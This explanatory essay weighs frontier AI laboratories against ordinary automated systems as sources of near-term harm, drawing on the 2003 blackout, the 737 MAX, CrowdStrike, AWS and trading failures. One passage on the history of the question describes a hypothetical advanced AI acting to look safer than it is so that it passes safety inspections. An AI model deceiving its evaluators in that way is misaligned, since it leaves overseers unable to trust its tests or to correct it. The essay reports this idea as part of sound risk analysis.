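# Frontier AI laboratories or other automated systems: which is the main source of near-term danger?

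## What exactly is being compared?

Frontier AI laboratories are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Banks, exchanges, airlines, utilities and factories run far more automated systems than these laboratories build. Most of those systems are simpler, and many are ordinary software with no AI. Both kinds of system can do serious harm. People disagree about which is the main source of danger in the near term (from now to about the end of 2029), partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they mean different things by "main source".

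### The two groups

A *frontier system* is a model or agent that a frontier laboratory built, whether the laboratory is still testing it, uses it internally or sells it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. *Other deployed systems* are automated systems that no frontier laboratory built and that are used in finance, infrastructure or industry, with or without machine learning. The categories are based on who built the system rather than how much damage it could do, since the potential damage is what needs to be compared.

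Suppose a laboratory is testing how well an agent can break into practice computers. Nobody outside the laboratory has bought the agent or uses it, so it counts only as a frontier system.

A rule-based trading program is an equally clear example of the other kind of system. Programmers at a trading firm write down the conditions for buying and selling, and the program follows them in a fraction of a second. It has learned nothing from data, and no laboratory helped build it. Trading programs in general are widely used. *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, an older London Review of Books article on automated markets, reports that orders from people made up less than half of all US share trading.

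Suppose a bank rents a laboratory's model, writes instructions for it, connects it to customers' accounts and lets it move money between them. The resulting assistant belongs to both groups, because the laboratory built the model and the bank built the assistant. It contains an *embedded model*, which is a laboratory's model that runs inside a product or process that another organisation operates. The laboratory is the model's *developer*. The bank is the *operator*, which puts the model to use and sets its permissions. If the assistant empties the wrong account, the loss could reasonably be counted under either group, and how to divide the responsibility is a separate problem.

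The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a committee with members in Chinese and foreign companies and universities, defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no threshold for size or computing power. Its definition covers both general-purpose and specialised domains, and includes the agents and robots that run on such models. A hedge fund's forecasting model might therefore count as frontier AI if it were the best of its kind, even though no AI laboratory trained it. People using different definitions could agree on the facts of every incident but disagree about which group caused more of them.

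### General-purpose and narrow AI

Most of the official literature also distinguishes general-purpose AI from narrow AI. *General-purpose AI*, such as the models behind chatbots, can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Narrow AI* specialises in one task or a few very similar ones, such as flagging suspicious card payments. The International AI Safety Report (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI. Bengio's group chose this focus because general-purpose AI had progressed fastest and researchers had studied and understood its risks less. They added that narrow AI "can pose significant risks", including biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations.

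The next edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), has a narrower scope still. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops several subjects covered the year before, including bias, privacy and environmental damage. Its scope is narrower because it is meant to complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. Neither edition compares general-purpose AI with everything else and finds it more dangerous, so a reader who cites them for that conclusion mistakes a decision about scope for a finding.

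The two distinctions do not match exactly. Under the 2025 edition's rules, a system is general-purpose if it is built on a general-purpose model, even one adapted for a narrower job. The bank's assistant is therefore general-purpose AI, even though it deals only with accounts. So is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can use it for many tasks within biology. The rule-based trading program is neither general-purpose nor narrow AI in this sense, because nobody trained it. The same is true of much of the world's automation, and the literature on AI risk contains little about it.

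### Three meanings of "main source of danger"

Someone who asks which group is the main source of danger may mean which has done the most harm so far, which is a question about records. They may instead mean which has the highest expected harm in the near term, calculated by multiplying each possible event's probability by its damage and adding the results. Or they may mean where a catastrophe is most likely to start. A catastrophe here is an event that kills thousands of people or more, or does damage on the scale of a national economic crisis.

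These three measures can easily give different answers, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that other deployed systems kill 1,000 people in ordinary failures by the end of 2029, at much the same rate as in the past, and that frontier systems kill 20. Suppose also that other deployed systems have a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with 5,000 deaths, and frontier systems a 1 per cent chance of causing one with a million. On these numbers, other deployed systems do the most harm now and are the most likely source of a catastrophe, but frontier systems carry the higher expected harm, at about 10,000 deaths against 1,150. If the million becomes 20,000, the expected harm from frontier systems falls to 220 deaths, and other deployed systems rank first on all three measures. The answer about expected harm therefore depends on the size of an event that has never happened, which is one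 reason the argument is so hard to settle.

The comparison also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, set the threshold at serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. A banking collapse that ruined one country would fall far short of their threshold, though it would count as a catastrophe under a lower one. Using the higher threshold therefore excludes many of the events in which trading programs or power networks could plausibly be the main cause.

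Even within frontier AI, present harm and possible catastrophe involve different risks. The World Internet Conference committee judged that the most pressing current concerns are misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and critical systems, all of which had already led to real harm. It put catastrophic risks in a separate class because nobody yet understands well what could trigger them. The committee wanted fast response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and testing before deployment for harms that may be irreversible. The choice among the three meanings therefore affects what a government or company would do next.

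### Accident, misuse and structural harm

For some years, writers on AI risk sorted harms into *misuse*, in which people put a system to unethical ends, and *accidents*, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes and leave out a good deal. They gave the example of railways and the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains ran as designed and no one misused them, yet they may have helped to bring about the war and to widen it.

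They called this perspective structural. A rough test for it is whether changing the behaviour of one person or one engineer would reduce the risk. If the risk would stay about the same, the trouble lies in the situation. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. *Structural harm* in this sense comes from many systems, people or organisations interacting, with no single fault behind it.

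An event that looks like an accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that better engineering might have helped, but that different incentives would have too.

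Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since refined the scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They kept misuse and structural risk but in effect split accidents into mistakes and misalignment. In a *mistake*, the AI system does not know that its output will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their test for structural risk is close to the one from 2019. A harm is structural if no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. They also warn that the categories overlap.

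Blame doesn't reliably separate these categories. In a comment on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk), Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents but still blame Boeing for them. He uses "structural" for harm where no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Another participant in the discussion placed negligence, where nobody intends the harm but somebody should have prevented it, between accident and misuse.

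Structural harm is also the hardest of these to count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts each one by whether the harm first arose in the system's own output, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as markets and institutions. Giving each incident only one label keeps the coding consistent, but a pricing error that hurts one firm and then spreads through a whole market would count as a fault in the system's output. Much of the literature on structural harm among AI systems uses constructed cases instead. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops two, one in smart grids (electricity networks that software helps to balance) and one in social welfare. These cases show how such harm could arise but don't measure how often it does.

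### Where the question came from

Writers on AI risk once used trading programs as their best real example. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that even the narrow AI of their day sometimes did harm before a supervisor could react. They cited the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge and recovery in US share prices that rapid automated trading had contributed to. High-frequency trading programs, they wrote, decide within fractions of a second, "far too fast to keep humans in the loop". A firm that made its program wait for a person's approval would lose to one that did not. They expected the same pressure to hand over control in any field with high stakes, opponents and a need for speed, such as fraud detection, corporate management and warfare.

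The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a different lesson from the crash in his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the blog post *Book Review* (2026). He wrote that automation helped both to cause the crash and to end it, because the exchange had installed logic that automatically suspended trading when prices moved too far. Someone had foreseen that events might move too quickly for people to respond. Bostrom took this as a sign that safety functions must be in place beforehand and run without waiting for a human.

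These writers used the trading program as an illustration, and the machines they worried about did not yet exist. *Groundwork for AI Safety Engineering* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned that advanced AI would bring hazards different in kind from ordinary software failures. For instance, a program might work out that passing its safety inspections would help it achieve its goals, and so act to appear safer than it was. Rule-based trading programs don't do this. If MIRI was right, a long record of failures in ordinary automation is little help in judging the worst that a laboratory's system could do.

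By November 2023 governments were concentrating on the risks from frontier laboratories. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, they issued a declaration stating that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity risks. The declaration also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit, and its focus on the frontier follows the declaration's wording.

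### The two views in brief

Those who think the laboratories are the main danger base their case on adversaries. Ordinary safety engineering works well against accidental errors, but a criminal using a capable model will look for gaps in the defences, and a model acting against its developer's intentions might too. Shah and colleagues reason that testing and similar practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They therefore judge severe harm from AI mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, though they concede that this is partly because their bar for severe harm is very high. On this view, the worst harm an adversary can do with a model increases as the model becomes more capable.

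The opposing view is that other deployed systems are the main near-term danger, even without an adversary or great intelligence. These systems already run essential services and have already done damage. Many have *tight coupling*, a design in which a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Many organisations also share a *common dependence* on one supplier, component or model, so a single fault hits them all at once. A simple program that many services depend on can therefore do more harm than a highly capable one in a test environment. Testing each system separately offers limited protection because the danger lies in how the systems connect. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their paper because a developer can do much less about them, so their ranking of mistakes below misuse and misalignment does not address this argument.

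## What damage have automated systems in infrastructure and industry done?

Four cases between 2003 and 2025 show most of the ways automated systems other than frontier AI do damage. A blackout cut power to about 50 million people, two airliner crashes killed 346, a faulty security update disabled more than eight million computers, and a fault at a cloud-computing company disrupted services that relied on it, for most of a day. No frontier laboratory was involved in any of them. The programs that failed were ordinary software following rules that programmers had written.

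### The 2003 blackout

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, relied on a computer system to warn its control room when a power line failed. At about 2.14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, that system began to break down. A coding error let two processes in the alarm software write to the same block of data at once. The Register (2004) reported that the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up, and the server failed within half an hour. A backup server took over and then failed too. Engineers call this error a *race condition* because the result depends on which process acts first. It appears only when the timing is exactly wrong, so testing can easily miss it. Finding this one took weeks of searching through millions of lines of code and data.

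The software failure left the operators with no new alarms, as on a quiet day, but it did not itself cut anyone's power. Between 3.05 and 3.57 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched trees and went out of service. The operators did not know, and so "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

Electricity then shifted to smaller lines, which also began to fail. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry, records that about an hour passed between the first of the three line failures and the loss of another large line, just before 4.06 p.m. Less than five minutes later, the grid across the north-east was breaking up into disconnected islands. Automatic devices had been cutting off lines and generators to protect them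 from damage, and each disconnection put more strain on those that remained. Operators with working alarms would have had an hour to act before the last five minutes, when the grid was failing too fast for anyone to keep up.

The Task Force reported estimates that the outage cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Canada lost a net 18.9 million hours of work, and its gross domestic product fell by 0.7 per cent that August. These figures do not include deaths.

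The software was only one cause of the blackout. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarised the causes in the Task Force's final report as operator error, line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which is the part of an alternating-current supply that keeps the voltage up. Either better tree trimming or a working alarm might have prevented the blackout. The Task Force most urgently demanded mandatory reliability rules, with substantial penalties for companies that broke them.

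### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In the 737 MAX crashes, software acted directly on the aircraft. Boeing had given this version of the 737 larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle at which the oncoming air met the wing. If the measured angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight and did not compare its reading with the other's.

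On 29 October 2018, a vane measuring the angle of the oncoming air on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, responded by pushing the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft the day before by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely.

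An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about the switches, and this crew used them. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS forced the nose down again.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the company's safety analysis assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing then changed the software to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS had worked as designed in both accidents, and the error was in giving it so much control over the tail based on a single sensor.

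### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files with new patterns to look for. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a new version of one such file, Channel File 291.

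Sologic, a company that teaches accident analysis, explains from public documents that Falcon's design for this type of file had 21 input fields, but the code that fed in the data supplied only 20 values. The Content Validator approved the file. A second program, the Content Interpreter, then tried to read a 21st value and accessed memory beyond the end of its data. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* confirms that this error crashed the Windows kernel. The computers then restarted and crashed repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of Windows systems caught in this loop at more than 8 million. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their computers.

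SecurityWeek lists three technical failures from CrowdStrike's own inquiry: a mismatch between what the validator checked and what the interpreter received, the interpreter's ability to read outside its data, and the lack of a specific test. Correcting any of them would probably have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with a small group, their computers would have crashed first and the company could have stopped the release.

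Recovery was slow because a computer that crashes while starting up can't easily download a fix, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike also examined whether a criminal could have used the bug to take over a computer, and concluded that one could not. The company was judging its own product, though it says that others have reviewed the work. The affected organisations had installed Falcon to improve their security, and those that had installed it most widely had the most machines to repair.

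### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations, and its services include a database called DynamoDB. A program that needs the database first looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them automatically.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the updating went wrong in its Northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025. A program called the Planner writes plans that match addresses to working equipment. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate places, so that the failure of one does not stop the work. That night two of them interfered with each other:

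1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans. A second Enactor picked one up and applied it quickly.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor, having finished, started a routine deletion of old plans. It deleted the plan that the first had just put in place.

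This removed every address for the database in that region and left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair. The cause was a race condition, the same kind of error that had stopped FirstEnergy's alarms 22 years earlier.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the start, but most of the outage was still to come. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that must check in with each physical server every few minutes, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the checks failed and the servers' registrations began to expire. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

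AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively until all the registrations were back at 5.28 a.m. New servers then started without working connections because of a backlog of network settings. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers too early and removed sound equipment, restored it when it passed the next check, and removed it again. At 9.36 a.m. the engineers turned off the automatic removal. The disruption ended at 2.20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the original fault was gone, and some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable until the next morning.

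AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours during the outage. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an internal account system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system returned invalid data, so the bypass did not activate and the site blocked legitimate users.

The effects went beyond AWS's direct customers. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. AWS has not given a total for its customers' losses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier September failure in which trouble with the same database also spread to other services. After the 2025 outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the error.

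### Why small faults did so much damage

In all four accidents, software or its operators relied on information without an independent check, meaning one unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the information itself. MCAS took its readings from a single vane. The delayed Enactor relied on its own earlier check, and FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. CrowdStrike did have a checking program, but it shared the mistaken assumption about the number of inputs.

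Spare equipment helped less than one might expect. FirstEnergy's backup server failed like the server it replaced, and MCAS did not use the 737 MAX's second vane. AWS had three Enactors, but the fault arose from the interaction between two of them. Duplicates protect well against parts that wear out at random, but much less well against a design mistake, because every copy contains it.

The damage spread so far because many users depended on the same software. A miscounted input field affected eight million machines because so many organisations had chosen one supplier. In a program with one user, the same error would have caused only minor, brief disruption. Every 737 MAX carried the same flight-control software, so the first crash was a warning about the whole fleet.

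Tight coupling affected how much time people had to respond. The Ohio failure crossed state lines in minutes. At AWS, the links between services mattered more than speed. One missing address led to expired registrations, then missing network settings, then false health checks. Engineers could intervene at each stage, but they first had to work out what was happening. How long an outage lasts can therefore depend more on the recovery than on the original fault, so comparing systems only by how likely they are to fail will miss much of the harm.

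None of these accidents was large enough to count as a catastrophe. Even the highest estimate of the blackout's cost, $10 billion, was less than a thousandth of US economic output that year. The accidents matter mainly in judging which group has done more harm so far.

### Driver-assistance crashes

In cars, machine learning does control something dangerous. Level 2 driver assistance steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Carmakers have already fitted it to millions of vehicles. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) is meant to do all the driving within set conditions. Both commonly use machine learning to recognise the road and what is on it.

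The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected crash reports on both since 2021. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company the order names must report a Level 2 crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash was serious. A crash counts as serious if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or the car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

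In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA estimates that it will receive 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, which it says is consistent with the number it receives under its current rules. It expects another 5,425 reports a year for automated driving systems, for which companies must also report many minor crashes.

These numbers are difficult to interpret. A report does not mean that the system caused the crash, and companies must report allegations before anyone has verified them. The totals combine fatal crashes with crashes that only set off an air bag. Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles have driven, so the counts alone do not give crash rates or show how the systems compare with human drivers. NHTSA describes the programme as an early warning of defects and cautions against using it for "apples-to-apples"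 comparisons.

The Level 2 total probably misses some crashes. Most of these cars are privately owned, and many cannot send crash data to their manufacturer, which may never learn that the system was on. A company whose cars transmit a lot of data can therefore look worse than one whose cars transmit little. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* also reports that since 2025 companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a car needed towing.

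Crash records for the more automated cars have the opposite problem, because they include many incidents that were minor or irrelevant. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a Level 4 or 5 system had been engaged, and stated that her figures supported no claim about safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, examined Level 4 records and discarded a quarter of them because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash (IIHS, 2026). It judged 78 per cent of the rest to be less severe than the crashes people normally report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records.

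The data show that learned systems from outside the frontier laboratories are regularly in use when serious crashes happen, but we cannot tell from them how many of those crashes a human driver would have avoided or how many others the systems prevented. Even a detailed investigation may trace a crash to something other than the learned part of the system, as in the 2018 Uber crash, where engineers had switched off emergency braking.

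### Should ordinary software count?

Of the cases so far, only those with cars involved programs that had learned their behaviour from data. Whether the other cases belong in the comparison depends partly on its purpose. A government that wants to prevent deaths and economic losses has good reason to include them, because a power cut does the same harm whatever kind of program contributed to it. The question is also about automated systems, so excluding most of them would decide the answer in advance.

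The line between AI and other automation is also not always clear. Agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), use a broad legal definition of AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The agencies include some systems without machine learning, such as ladder logic, the simple rule-based programming that runs much factory machinery. MCAS would arguably also count as AI under this definition.

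The counterargument is that these accidents show nothing about AI as most people now use the word. Programmers had written every rule in these systems, so engineers could find and correct the error afterwards. A learned model has no single faulty line, and CISA lists the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions among the risks of using one in a plant. A history of power cuts and software crashes also reveals little about misuse or misalignment.

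Ordinary automation is almost everywhere and has been running for decades, so it would lead any count of past harm even if it were much safer per hour of operation than a laboratory's agents. The accident inquiries also describe what went wrong but don't estimate the harm that automation prevents. AWS could hardly maintain hundreds of thousands of address records by hand, and people would make their own mistakes if it tried.

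Despite these objections, the accidents are direct evidence of the harm automated systems have done so far. They are also reasonable evidence of what happens when any program, whether or not it uses machine learning, controls something important using one unchecked input, or when thousands of organisations depend on it. They are weak evidence about faults specific to machine learning, which become more important as operators give learned models the kind of control that MCAS had.

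### How far machine learning controls physical processes

*Operational technology* is the equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers in a water-treatment works or a power station. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels from the sensors up to the business offices. CISA and its partners use these levels to list where AI has a role:

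| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and the devices that move or switch things | Supplies the data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Some modern controllers run small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators |
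| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and large language models (the kind behind chatbots) help with business processes; other models analyse plant data |

Machine learning in the lower levels mostly means small predictive models. Large language models are typically used in the business levels, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Most of the listed uses end with an alert or a recommendation to a person. The clearest exception is at Level 1, where a model may help run a local process directly. The agencies' worked example is a similarly modest, imaginary system that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk they name is that the owner might replace equipment too early.

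The list includes both established and potential uses, and the agencies do not estimate how many plants have adopted any of them. It shows where learned models might be found, but not what share of industrial equipment they control.

The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice. Some AI systems may also respond too slowly for processes with strict timing, or fail to meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. If a model's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.

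Several of their warnings resemble the earlier accidents. They expect AI to introduce new ways for a plant to fail, and list an increased risk of cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions". False alarms could distract operators. Staff who come to rely on a model could miss something important when the model misses it, and could lose the skills they need to fall back on manual control.

A plant can also acquire AI without developing it, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in, which may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners tell operators to ask suppliers which AI features a product contains and where any models run, and to insist on being able to switch those features off. Without those answers, a utility might not know that it relies on the same model as many others, and a faulty update to that model could reach all of them at once.

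## Can automated trading and banking cause a financial crisis?

Automated trading has helped cause a market crash that lasted about half an hour, and it once cost a large broker more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither event became a financial crisis, in which banks and markets can no longer provide the payments, savings and credit that households and businesses need. Share prices can fall a long way without causing one. To cause a crisis, an automated failure would probably have to leave banks with huge losses, drain their cash or shut down their computers.

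### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already worried about Greek government debt before the flash crash began, and by 2.30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of US shares was down about 2.5 per cent. The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole index, or to protect themselves against a fall, without buying or selling the shares.

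At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When the company had made a sale of this size before, it took price and time into account and did part of the work by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official inquiry by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

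A program that follows volume can end up chasing its own sales. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, the total hardly changes. But suppose that fast traders buy them and pass them on, so that each one changes hands six times within the minute. The 900 contracts then add 5,400 to the volume, and the program sells more in the next minute:

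| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Contracts everyone trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 15,400 |
| 2 | about 1,390 | about 18,300 |
| 3 | about 1,650 | about 19,900 |

With these invented numbers, the program's sales level off just below 2,000 contracts a minute, more than twice their starting rate. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the sales would keep growing, because each contract sold would lead the program to sell 1.08 more (9 per cent of 12) a minute later.

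The real market behaved much like this. High-frequency traders, who rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then began to sell them. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., buying and reselling to one another, and finished with only about 200 more than they had at the start. Trading was heavy, but offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

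The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculated that the E-Mini fell 5.1 per cent in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4 per cent in the 23 minutes after it. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2.51 p.m., while prices were rising, so the fall ended because buyers came back.

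Some shares fell much further than the index. Many firms had set their trading systems to switch off if prices moved too far, which was sensible for each firm. But so many switched off together that there were no real buyers or sellers for some orders. These orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that dealers post far from the market price because they must quote something. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

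Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 8.58 per cent at its lowest point and 3.30 per cent at the close. Much of the loss at the close had come before the crash began.

People still argue about how much blame the fast traders deserve. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that they did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at each price just ahead of slower traders. They also thought that such events shake confidence but probably do little to keep markets from functioning. The study and the official inquiry are not independent, because the regulators drew partly on an early version of the study and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

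### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

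The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains how Power Peg, an old piece of Knight's trading code, was switched on. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, where the marker still activated Power Peg. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

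When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth responded to the marker by running Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. The company had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring program sent no automatic alerts, so somebody had to watch the screen and remember the limits. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about an error with Power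 Peg before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and no one acted on them.

The episode ended when Knight stopped sending orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, and its parent company merged with another trading company, GETCO, the following July. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty. The orders affected other investors too. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. But most of the loss fell on Knight, and the rest of the market did not depend on SMARS, which normally handled about 1 per cent of US share trading.

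Starting five days before the failure, Knight released its new code in stages, a few servers at a time, a precaution that CrowdStrike later skipped. The staged release did not help, because the old code did nothing until the new scheme began, so each stage looked like a success.

### Models that sell together

The mutual fund's program and Power Peg each followed simple rules at one company. A newer worry is that many companies will use models that make the same decision at the same time. Suppose that ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same shares, and each has a model that sells a tenth of them if the price falls by 3 per cent. After such a fall, £1 billion of shares reaches the market at once. The price falls further, and the models may sell again. Economists call this *herding*, though the funds need not be copying one another. If the funds set different thresholds, the sales would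 be spread out and other investors would have time to buy.

Investors can herd, making similar trades at the same time, without AI. After Israel and the United States went to war with Iran in early 2026, hedge funds rushed to unwind similar positions in gilts (UK government bonds). The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that they cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21 per cent. The committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system as a whole, judged that this had amplified the rise in the government's borrowing costs. The market coped, partly because funds could still borrow against their bonds. The committee did not blame automated systems, so this is evidence of what happens when a few large funds follow similar strategies, whether people or machines choose them.

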